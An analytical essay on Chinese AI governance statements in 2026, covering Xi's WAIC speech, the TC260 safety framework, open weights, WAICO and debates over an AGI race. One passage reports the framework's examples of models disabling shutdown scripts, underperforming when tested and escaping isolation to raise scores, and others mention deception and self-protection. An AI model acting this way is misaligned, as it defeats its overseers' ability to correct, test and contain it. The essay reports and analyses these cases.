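Three texts from the summer of 2026 contain most of this argument. The most authoritative is Xi's July 17 keynote at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi 2026), he mentions the United States only once, as the place where young scholars first proposed the concept of AI seventy years earlier. Without naming anyone, he opposes "overstretching the national security concept" and says that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which is a no-monopoly claim. He also makes the stewardship claim, describing China as a responsible major country that provides public goods and keeps AI safe, but he leaves out the usual comparison that it does so better than others.

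Xue and Chen (2026) expanded the speech into a fuller argument in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, published on the theory page of *People's Daily* on August 20. Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, and Chen Ying works at a research center for Xi Jinping Thought. Each of the article's four parts opens with a quotation from Xi, so the two scholars are explaining the official line more than testing it. But they supply some of the comparison Xi left out, accusing "certain countries" of using AI governance to protect their own technological advantage and offering China's way of regulating AI as a solution for everyone.

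*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), published on the website China-US Focus on June 4, is the earliest and boldest of the three texts. In it, Li Yan of CICIR responds to Anthropic's decision to give its Mythos model only to selected partners. She writes that China does not see itself as a strategic competitor but as "a defender of global AI security". A few paragraphs earlier, she calls the moment a chance for China to show the advantages of its system and "seize the initiative in institutional competition".

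Li denies that China is a competitor but hopes it will win the competition, which is odd. Perhaps she means that China competes to govern AI well, which need not harm anyone, rather than for supremacy. But she also wants China to break the West's technological monopolies and treats self-reliance in AI as a fundamental national interest. These aims are ordinary for a large country, though they make it harder to read the essay as describing a disinterested guardian.

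### Development and security

The idea that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重) predates these texts and appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, whose text China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the phrase can cover a model that deceives its operators, a cyberattack on a power station and political unrest.

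Foreign readers of Xi's speech received a firmer promise of safety than Chinese officials did. In the Chinese text, Xi says that China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety or security). The translators replaced this with the statement that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development," perhaps only to make the sentence smoother.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how Chinese experts turn the formula into guidance. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the framework under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, and had issued earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The new version repeats the commitment to equal weight, but it also calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and the prevention of risk the starting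 point and the goal, so officials can quote it in support of either aim. Equal weight is easy to promise while the two aims agree, but the formula gives no guidance when a laboratory could be safer only by being slower.

That question came up in public in September, when a reporter asked the foreign ministry about calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development. According to *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, that it wants safeguards against AI getting out of control, and that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. The report contains no answer on whether China would slow down.

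The evidence that China already strikes the right balance is thin. Xue and Chen write that regulators acted promptly against privacy leaks and excessive data collection. That would be to their credit, but a government can protect consumers well and still be unready for models that evade human control. Li contrasts China with a Western habit of developing first and governing later. She expects China to do better because it can mobilize resources, use AI on an enormous scale, and draw on its experience with digital governance. But a state that can mobilize resources for safety can equally use them for a crash program to catch up. Her claim is also a forecast, since she writes that the Chinese model "may" avoid Western weaknesses.

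Chinese experts are more modest when speaking to a domestic audience. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new framework, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology center said that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails and for back doors in open-source components. The framework is guidance, not binding law, though a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) said that regulators could still judge companies by it.

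Still, the official tone has changed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, recalls that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it dutifully in a list. Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu thinks the tone changed because decision makers considered the dangers of the most advanced models remote while Chinese models lagged, and now see safety as part of credible global leadership. She leaves open whether action will follow. On her account, a stronger China takes safety more seriously, which helps the Chinese case, but the same would be true of any country whose models approached the frontier.

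### What "controllable" means

Xi promises that AI will be "controllable" (可控), a word that has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's collection that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean that people can stop or correct a machine, which is how most foreigners will understand it.

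These texts show real concern about machines escaping control. At the end of his speech, Xi calls for constantly improved measures "to forestall loss of control" (失控). According to Arcesati, this was his first known reference to loss of control as a danger of AI in particular, although he had raised it in January when discussing future technologies in general. Two months after the speech, TC260 copied his sentence about keeping AI under human control into its framework almost word for word. The framework also describes models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their scores. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that the speed and direction of this process might exceed what humans can foresee and control.

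Western safety researchers worry about the same things. Xue and Chen also mention deception, evasion of human intervention and self-protection, adding that these have appeared mainly in simulated tests. Before the September framework was published, Arcesati doubted that China's leaders were concerned about alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend) in the way that foreign specialists are. The framework lists poor alignment in training as a cause of unreliable safeguards, which partly answers her doubt by showing that the experts who advise the government understand the problem. It is still unclear how much weight the leadership gives their advice.

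Li uses "controllable" differently when she calls for "independent and controllable technological capabilities". She means technology that foreigners cannot take away. TC260 even lists American-style export controls as an AI safety risk under supply-chain security, warning that "individual countries" use technological monopolies to cut others off from chips, software and services. By this definition, a Chinese chip industry is a safety measure. This is partly reasonable, because patients may be in danger if a hospital's AI system loses its supplier. But self-reliance does not make a model easier to control, and it would remove one of the few ways other countries have to slow a reckless Chinese project.

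"Controllable" can also mean controllable by the party. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that human control in China effectively means control by key party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The framework partly supports this reading. One failure its drafters want to prevent is an attacker getting a model past its guardrails to produce "illegal information", which in Chinese law includes political speech. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the framework's previous version also combined new concern about loss of control with the party's long-standing focus on information content.

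Chinese experts treat the political and technical meanings of "controllable" as connected. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the previous framework guarded national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Chatham House's reading is therefore too narrow if it implies that talk of human control is only a cover for censorship. Foreigners who take "controllable" as a purely technical promise are also mistaken.

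The two main meanings of "safe" differ in who benefits. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably works for whoever gives the instructions. China could therefore keep its AI perfectly controllable, in the sense of free from accidents, and so make it a better tool for repression. Anthropic's fear that AI will free autocrats from needing people to enforce their rule is about AI that obeys them. Party control might still help prevent accidents, since a government that can give orders to every laboratory can halt a dangerous project quickly. But officials would have to hear about the danger in time, and engineers may hesitate to report it in a system that punishes unwelcome news.

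### Open weights, monopoly and misuse

The argument for open weights is the strongest part of the Chinese case because it depends least on trusting Beijing. Once a company in Kenya has downloaded a model to its computers, no government elsewhere can switch it off. Anthropic's foreign customers had no such protection against the Commerce Department's June order. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, cites reports that the order unnerved American technology executives, who feared it would undermine Washington's campaign to sell AI abroad. He adds the familiar arguments that open models let researchers examine them, give poorer countries technology they could not afford to develop, and allow many outsiders to look for alignment failures.

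Xue and Chen focus on poorer countries. They write that only a handful of states can build a large model from scratch and that most of the core research takes place in China and the United States. They give scores from the International Monetary Fund's AI readiness index, on which rich countries scored 0.68 in April 2024, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. Open models let the lowest-scoring countries adapt existing technology to their own needs. As proof of China's contribution, they cite a figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. They also point to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released around the time of WAIC. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open model yet.

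Kimi K3 also illustrates how a country can download a model and still depend on foreign companies. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip. A country without large data centers will have to rent them, quite possibly from an American or Chinese company, and it will need the developer again when it wants a better model. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's collection that the popularity of open models gives China a rare opportunity to cultivate "global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the whole set of chips, software and models.

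Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, goes further in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments collected by the Slovak research institute CEIAS. She reads Xi's speech as a plan to dominate the next phase of AI by making open models the world's default. "Dominate" seems too strong, much as "monopoly" is when Chinese writers apply it to American models. A default supplier influences standards and habits, but it cannot cut off a customer who already has the weights. García Herrero also points out that companies struggle to charge for models they give away, so Chinese firms may not be able to afford this for long.

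Chinese experts acknowledge that openness allows misuse. TC260 warns that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards of an open model, and that nobody can repair every copy at once. Anthropic also raises the first problem, but the second may matter more. The provider of a closed model can correct a flaw for all customers the day it learns of it, while a flaw in a downloaded model persists wherever someone keeps the old copy. The framework also criticizes closed models because their rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and users cannot adjust the models. It does not conclude that either kind is safer overall.

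Xue and Chen come close to the same problem when they warn that a shared vulnerability can make many applications built on similar models all fail together. That concern applies to any model that dozens of economies build on, including the Chinese models they want to spread worldwide, but they don't notice that it affects their own argument.

Li's criticism of the Mythos release has a similar gap, because she does not say what Anthropic should have done instead. She accepts that such a model could penetrate banks, power grids and defense systems, but she calls the restricted release an "exclusive AI club" and an attempt to stay ahead through closed monopolization. Publishing the weights would have ended the exclusivity, but it would also have given the model to every criminal group with enough hardware to run it. An international body could have decided who received access, which would fit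 Li's call for multilateral coordination. Access would still have been restricted, though the selection would have been fairer.

Open weights therefore reduce one danger but add to another, and the trade-off gets worse as models improve. Wide access to a model that can do little harm is worth far more than the ability to withdraw it, but an irreversible release is hard to defend when the model can break into a power grid. Schaefer thinks this growing risk and the cost of training will make it difficult for Chinese companies to keep publishing their best work, although she took Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up on open source.

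Beijing may already be reconsidering open weights. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' model weights. Arcesati could not tell whether such talks reflected worry about unsafe models or about losing know-how. Restrictions could be sensible for either reason, but the third premise would then mostly not hold for future models. The same argument would favor American companies if they published the best weights, and Chatham House notes that Nvidia, an American company, has released an open model.

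### Public goods and the United Nations

China has presented AI as a gift to the world since well before Xi's speech. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of a plan released at the previous year's WAIC, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind." Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily withhold. Published model weights and published safety research both come close to meeting this definition.

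The rest of what China offers is mostly development aid. In his speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programs over five years, centers for AI applications with six regional groups, and the use of a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. This aid is worthwhile, and the weather warnings may save lives, but China can choose who receives it and can withdraw it. The training comes to about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Xue and Chen argue that it improves safety because countries with trained officials can identify risks, enforce standards and negotiate for themselves. That is plausible, but trained officials would help much more against misuse of AI within their own countries than against a dangerous model built in Shanghai or San Francisco.

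The most ambitious of the Chinese offers is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the signatories. Iran, Vietnam, Sudan, Brunei and Togo signed on July 31, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, there were 38 founding members. Xinhua reported that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and was still setting up the organization.

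WAICO could make the world safer if it limited what its strongest member can do, but there is little sign that it will. According to Xinhua, the agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, to consultation and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The foreign ministry said in November that the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries. Neither report mentions inspections, limits on dangerous models or a procedure for complaints against a member. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, writes in its collection that little is known about how WAICO will work or who will pay for it. So far, she sees it as a way to group together projects that China was already running with individual countries.

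WAICO's membership is a bigger obstacle to restraining China than its Shanghai headquarters. The United Nations is based in New York, and that has not made it an American instrument. Chatham House describes all 29 original signatories of WAICO as countries of the Global South, including Russia, which the term does not usually cover. None of them has AI laboratories that rival China's, and many hope for Chinese technology and training, which gives them a reason not to object to Chinese conduct. WAICO might still restrain China more weakly, through reputation. China has promised dozens of governments that it will share AI and keep it under human control, and breaking those promises would do it some diplomatic harm.

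Michael Caster, who works on China for the free-speech organization ARTICLE 19, expects influence to flow mainly in the other direction. He argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions shape international practice by training officials and setting technical standards, and that WAICO will help normalize "cyber sovereignty", the Chinese doctrine that each state may govern technology within its borders as it likes. In practice, he says, this means deferring to state control of information. Blablová partly disagrees about the method, and thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread with Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents.

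China backs its stated support for the United Nations with action, but selectively. In his speech, Xi recalled that the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus. *What leadership for global stability?* (2026), from the French policy institute IDDRI, describes China's new organizations as complementary or parallel to the UN system and says they increasingly aim to integrate into it. Caster observes that Beijing prefers UN processes run by governments alone to those that also give companies and civil society a role. This preference fits the no-monopoly claim, because an assembly of states gives Togo the same vote as the United States. It also constrains China little, since General Assembly resolutions on such matters are not binding and China, like the United States, has a veto in the Security Council.

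Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggests a harder test of Chinese principles. Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations or the uniqueness of national cultures. Taiwan is building a language model from its own government's data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, to depend less on Chinese models and training data. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, however often it calls for respect for other cultures. Taiwan is an unusual case because Beijing regards it as part of China. But Beijing can easily respect other countries' choices when it has no strong preferences of its own, so cases where it does have them are more informative.

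### From good conduct to a steadier world

Even if all four premises were true, they would not show that the world becomes safer as China grows stronger. Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under *People's Daily*, came close to asserting that conclusion the day after Xi's speech, in an editorial titled *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China for solutions* (2026). Yet a country can offer good solutions without having the most powerful AI, as the European Union has tried to do with its regulation.

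A stronger China might make the world more stable by preventing Washington from deciding alone who receives advanced AI. This is the most natural reading of Xi's remark about solo performances. The argument is reasonable, but it supports rough equality and would count against China if China pulled ahead. China might also set an example that others copy, as Li hopes, but that depends more on sound rules than on a lead. Only the argument from open weights gets steadily stronger as Chinese capability grows, because better models are more useful to the people who receive them, though they are also more dangerous if misused.

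Another reason to be cautious about all the evidence of Chinese restraint and generosity is that it dates from when China was trying to catch up. Free models win customers from an established rival, and multilateral rules constrain the leading country, so a challenger has good reasons to favor both, whether or not it would keep to them as the leader. The reported talks about limiting foreign downloads came just as Chinese models were approaching the frontier. They are only talks, but they are what one would expect if openness had been partly a strategy for a country that was behind.

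Xue and Chen state a principle that could bind China in that position. They write that global AI governance "must not be dominated by a handful of technologically powerful nations", and they say China is one of the two countries where most of the core research takes place. Read literally, the principle does not exempt China. But they use it only to explain why developing countries need a larger voice, and they propose no limit on what China may do with its advantage.

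## Whether China says it should be ahead

China's leaders want their country to be ahead in AI, and they describe China as a responsible power. But official texts seldom say that the world would be safer with China ahead.

In *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council told officials to build "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. According to a summary on the legal website China Justice Observer, the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and be generally world-leading in theory, technology and application by 2030.

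Xi has used similar language inside the party. Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, quotes two of Xi's speeches to the Politburo, the party's inner leadership of about two dozen people. In 2018, Xi called AI a lever for seizing "the initiative in global scientific and technological competition". In April 2025, shortly after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, he told the Politburo to "win the advantage".

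The language of the March 2026 five-year plan is even more combative. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. He also pointed to military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions" and the aim of winning "the strategic initiative".

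Scholars usually put it more gently. In a March 2026 round table in the Chinese edition of Global Times (*以开源AI之“水”促世界共享智能红利*), Li, Zhang and Wang compare American AI to oil, which its owners guard, and Chinese AI to water, which flows to everyone. One of them, Li Zheng of CICIR, wrote that being ahead "of course" matters, but that technology should ultimately serve society.

The table sorts eight passages by the claims they contain.

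| Date | Speaker and audience | Passage, in brief | Which of the four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, to officials | Build a first-mover advantage in AI | None: an aim to be ahead, with no safety reason |
| April 2025 | Xi, to the Politburo | Win the advantage in AI | None: an aim to be ahead, with no safety reason |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan, for officials | Win the strategic initiative in fierce international competition | None: an aim to be ahead, with no safety reason |
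| March 2026 | Li Zheng, to Chinese readers | Being ahead matters, but technology should serve society | Stewardship, with an aim to be ahead |
| June 2026 | Li Yan, to foreign readers | China defends global AI security and can seize the initiative in institutional competition | Stewardship, close to lead |
| July 2026 | Xi, to foreign guests at WAIC | AI should not be one country's solo performance, and China provides public goods | No-monopoly and stewardship |
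| July 2026 | Liang and Hu, to foreign readers | The United States is the real supervillain | Danger and stewardship |
| August 2026 | Xue and Chen, in *People's Daily* | A handful of powerful nations must not dominate AI governance | No-monopoly and stewardship |

Audience explains much of the pattern. Xi talks about advantage to the officials who have to obtain it, and about sharing to foreigners who might fear it. A reader could combine the two speeches into a claim that China should be ahead, but Xi doesn't make that connection himself. Li Yan comes closest to making it.

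These eight passages are only examples, and a wider search would probably find blunter claims from individual scholars. But if the leadership wanted people to believe that a Chinese lead would make the world safer, Xi would likely make that argument in his speeches on AI. He didn't make it in his WAIC address, where it would have been most useful.

The two governments' ambitions are fairly similar. Chorzempa found "striking similarities" between China's five-year plan and Trump's AI Action Plan. Both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and call for faster development and wider use. He also quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", but nothing he quotes from the Chinese plan goes that far, since a country can win the initiative in a fierce competition and still have rivals.

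English translations can make Chinese statements sound stronger than they are. Johnson translates Xi's phrase from April 2025 (占领先机、赢得优势) as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage." The word 先机 means an opening that goes to whoever moves early, and nothing in it corresponds to "decisive". In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) describe the 2017 plan's "attention-grabbing goal" of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and the adjective in the original (主要) can mean "major" as well as "primary", so the State Council may have meant one leading center among several. Its wish for a first-mover advantage is harder to read this way, because only one country can move first.

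### Whether China is racing to AGI

If China's leaders shared the American fear that the first country to reach AGI could dominate all others, their general talk of advantage would be much closer to what Aschenbrenner meant.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of this. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that line in support of its argument. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that Beijing was acting on the idea of a decisive lead, but he did not dismiss the idea itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling it plausible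 that AI will one day allow the leading country to hold its advantage indefinitely.

Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the United States were racing China. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

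"Almost entirely" is a little too strong, since China's own 2017 plan first alarmed Americans. Transformer recounts that the consultancy Booz Allen and a Washington think tank responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. But the State Council had written about innovation and industry, and Americans added the idea of superintelligence.

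*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for the skeptics. Kyle Chan, who studied Chinese industrial policy at RAND before joining the Brookings Institution, found one passing reference to AGI in the 2017 plan and none in Xi's remarks of April 2025. He suggests three reasons for this. Officials are unsure that current methods will lead to AGI. They do not expect the winner to take everything, because Chinese companies have often caught up quickly with technology invented by others. They also see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which countries use well or badly but do not win.

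Chan also names signs that would prove him wrong. A government sprinting toward AGI would import as many Nvidia chips as it could, take over the data centers of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop its laboratories from publishing their best models. When he wrote in February 2026, Beijing was doing none of these.

This is a better test than most in the debate, but some of the signs are ambiguous. A country that is not racing would be cautious about Nvidia chips, but so would one that is preparing for a long race and expects its supplier to cut it off. Chan himself told a House committee in April that China was pursuing a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make its own semiconductors. The evidence has also shifted slightly since his essay (Chan 2026). The five-year plan, published a month after the essay, commits China to exploring paths to AGI, and by August Chinese agencies were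 reportedly discussing limits on foreign downloads of model weights. Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's collection, called Beijing's signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thought it equally telling that there were any.

A country may also hold back because it lacks the means, so China's restraint while it is short of chips is weak evidence of what Beijing would do with plenty of them. In his testimony, Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Cai told Guancha.cn that American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, though she pointed out that the figure excludes Chinese state money. Lin Junyang, the head of Alibaba's Qwen team, acknowledged in January 2026 that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

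Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists heard an AI expert from a leading Chinese university tell a meeting in Tokyo that AGI was not driving party policy or most investment decisions (*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, 2025). The expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to sell useful products. This agrees with Chan's findings, but it comes from one unnamed academic at a dialogue meant to build trust with foreigners.

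Johnson argues the opposite, that the party pursues AGI and the wide use of AI together, each supporting the other, so its emphasis on applications doesn't mean it is indifferent to the frontier. His best evidence comes from institutions. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers are to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Shanghai started its own program in April 2025. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a summary from a Georgetown University research center, likewise describes credible Chinese scholars working on AGI under a mandate to win a "first mover advantage."

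Chinese governments fund AGI research, and Chan also mentions the Beijing institute. Johnson and Chan disagree about how much this research matters to the leadership, and Johnson's case relies heavily on inference. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and he treats the 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement. If Xi's silence about AGI is evidence that he wants it, it is hard to see what could count as evidence that he doesn't.

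### What 通用人工智能 means

Much of the disagreement is about the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two CSET analysts, consider its meaning settled. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation*, an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they explain that Ben Goertzel popularized the English term in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese one for the same concept. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

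However, the term's origin doesn't establish how officials use it twenty years later. Its first two characters (通用) are also an everyday word for "all-purpose". When China's industry ministry told officials at a June 2025 meeting to plan for both general large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific ones, it was probably sorting products by their range of uses. Johnson counts the meeting as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. He also cites contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui where hundreds of companies and teams presented applications of "general AI". These contests look much more like ordinary industrial promotion than an attempt to build a machine that matches human abilities.

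Chan relies on an article that *People's Daily* published in 2023, after the Politburo had used the term. Its author contrasts general AI with specialized AI (专用人工智能), which can do only particular tasks. This supports the general-purpose reading. But in the same passage, which Chan quotes, the author also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can draw inferences as a person does and solve unfamiliar problems creatively, which is close to what most Americans mean by AGI. The author's example, though, is a system that combines text, pictures and speech, which commercial models were already starting to do.

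A translator has to decide case by case how to render 通用人工智能, based on what the writer expects the technology to do. The meaning is clear with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, because he described a system with human-level abilities that would lead to a superintelligence able to improve itself. It is much less clear in the Beijing city measures of 2023, which mention new paths toward 通用人工智能 but mostly cover computing power, data and applications.

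The dispute matters a good deal for judging how fast China might move, but less for judging whether its claims mirror the American ones. Even if every official who wrote 通用人工智能 meant AGI in the full sense, that would show only that China wanted to build AGI, not that it believed it had to be first or that its lead would make others safer.

### The army newspaper on AGI and war

Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) offers a limited view of it. The article filled page seven of *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belong to the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the military's first large computer wargaming system.

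They write out 通用人工智能 once and then switch to the English letters "AGI", which their English translator takes as a sign that they mean the transformative kind. They mostly seem to mean that, but they also call large language models a representative form of AGI, which implies a much less demanding definition.

Rong and Hu expect AGI to upset the concept of war far more than mechanization or computer networks did, not merely improve existing weapons. They think it favors the attacker so strongly that the best defense becomes striking first, which makes war more likely. They also fear that countries trying to close a technological gap will field immature weapons. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he knows of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent, and they ask whether commanders could ever give a machine the authority to fire. They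 end by urging officers to study AGI so they don't fall behind, and to guard against an enemy using it in a surprise attack.

Rong and Hu do not see AI as another kind of electricity, so their article counts against Chan's account, at least for some respected military scholars. But they are afraid of being caught unprepared, and they never suggest that Chinese superiority would make anyone else safer. By their own reasoning, if AGI rewards whoever strikes first, other countries would have as much to fear from a Chinese lead as China has from an American one.

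The article's translator, who thinks Western analysts have neglected it, found no visible follow-up. Later Chinese military writing turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. The translator still concludes that it would be wrong to assume that nobody in the "uppermost echelons" thinks strategically about AGI. The translator may be right, but an essay by two academics is weak evidence of what China's leaders think, even though Xi has personally honored one of the two.

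### Ahead in what?

A country can lead in AI capability by having the best models, in adoption by having the most people and businesses using its technology, or in rule-making by having the most influence over standards and institutions. The democratic-lead argument is mainly about capability, and its advocates expect a lead there to bring influence over the rules. Chinese authors weight the three kinds of lead quite differently.

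*Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, finds that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, although its policymakers are not focused on getting to AGI first. But the reasons Chinese planners give for this effort, economic growth and an end to dependence on American chips and software, concern only China.

Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, builds a theory on this difference in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He contrasts an American "model-centric path", which concentrates money and computing power on ever better models, with a Chinese "general-purpose infrastructure path", which spreads AI through industry and public services. He expects the American approach to produce breakthroughs sooner, at the risk of getting stuck with one technique. He considers the Chinese approach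 steadier but thinks it is harder to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs hard to predict. He considers neither path superior, which is far from claiming that China should be ahead.

Lu overstates the contrast, though. He writes that China's strategy documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", but the five-year plan had used the Chinese term three months earlier. He also finds AGI in American documents about as readily as Johnson does in Chinese ones. He traces the American pursuit of AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report, which expected general AI to be at least decades away.

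Adoption gets far more attention. China's AI+ plan sets targets of 70 percent adoption at home by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. According to Chan's testimony, Chinese models have also spread abroad, overtaking American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although American companies earn much more because they charge for access.

In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng sets out a plan for China to win the AI contest. Di is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials, including those of the main planning agency and the foreign ministry. In September 2025 he argued that the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States would decide the contest, because the country whose AI learns from their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He wants China to use "state subsidies, financial support,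 diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt its technology, from household robots to military systems, and to sell at a loss if necessary. He calls this a land-grabbing mentality. He also compares the release of open models to Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists won over the villages before they attacked the cities.

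Di is describing the same open models that other Chinese authors present as a gift to poorer countries. The two descriptions are compatible, since a gift can also be good strategy, and a farmer in Kenya may not care why the model was free. But diplomatic pressure is hard to reconcile with Xi's objections to one country's dominance. Di thinks China should win even though he expects AI to divide humanity into those who control it and those it controls, and he doesn't claim that the world would be safer afterward.

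Cai, by contrast, told Guancha.cn that China should not try to pull middle powers such as France and Japan onto its side. She would rather China were one supplier among several, so that these countries could bargain harder with everyone, and she said explicitly that they should not exchange dependence on America for dependence on China. Both professors want Chinese AI to spread, but Di wants it to prevail, while Cai's position is consistent with the no-monopoly claim.

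Chinese authors do connect leading with safety when they discuss rule-making. Xue and Chen, like Li Yan, present Chinese governance as an example to others. This is a kind of claim to lead, but it is about having the best rules, which a country could in principle have with second-best models.

In practice, a lead in technology is hard to separate from a lead in rule-making. Li Zheng accuses the United States of turning its technological lead into power over rules, and China's own proposals would attract fewer governments if its models were poor. A Chinese official who believed that Chinese rules would make the world safer would therefore have a reason to want China to have the best models too, although Xue and Chen do not go as far as making that argument.

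## Whether the statements express what people in China believe

Xue and Chen may believe everything in their *People's Daily* article, but the article alone can't show whether they do. Chinese authors who call American dominance dangerous, or Chinese conduct responsible, may think it is true. They may also want to persuade foreigners, as a diplomat does when he presents WAICO to African governments. Or the party may require the wording. It settles on fixed formulations (提法), which officials repeat to show that they follow the party line, much as TC260 copied Xi's sentence about human control. These motives overlap, since an official can sincerely hold a view he would have had to voice anyway.

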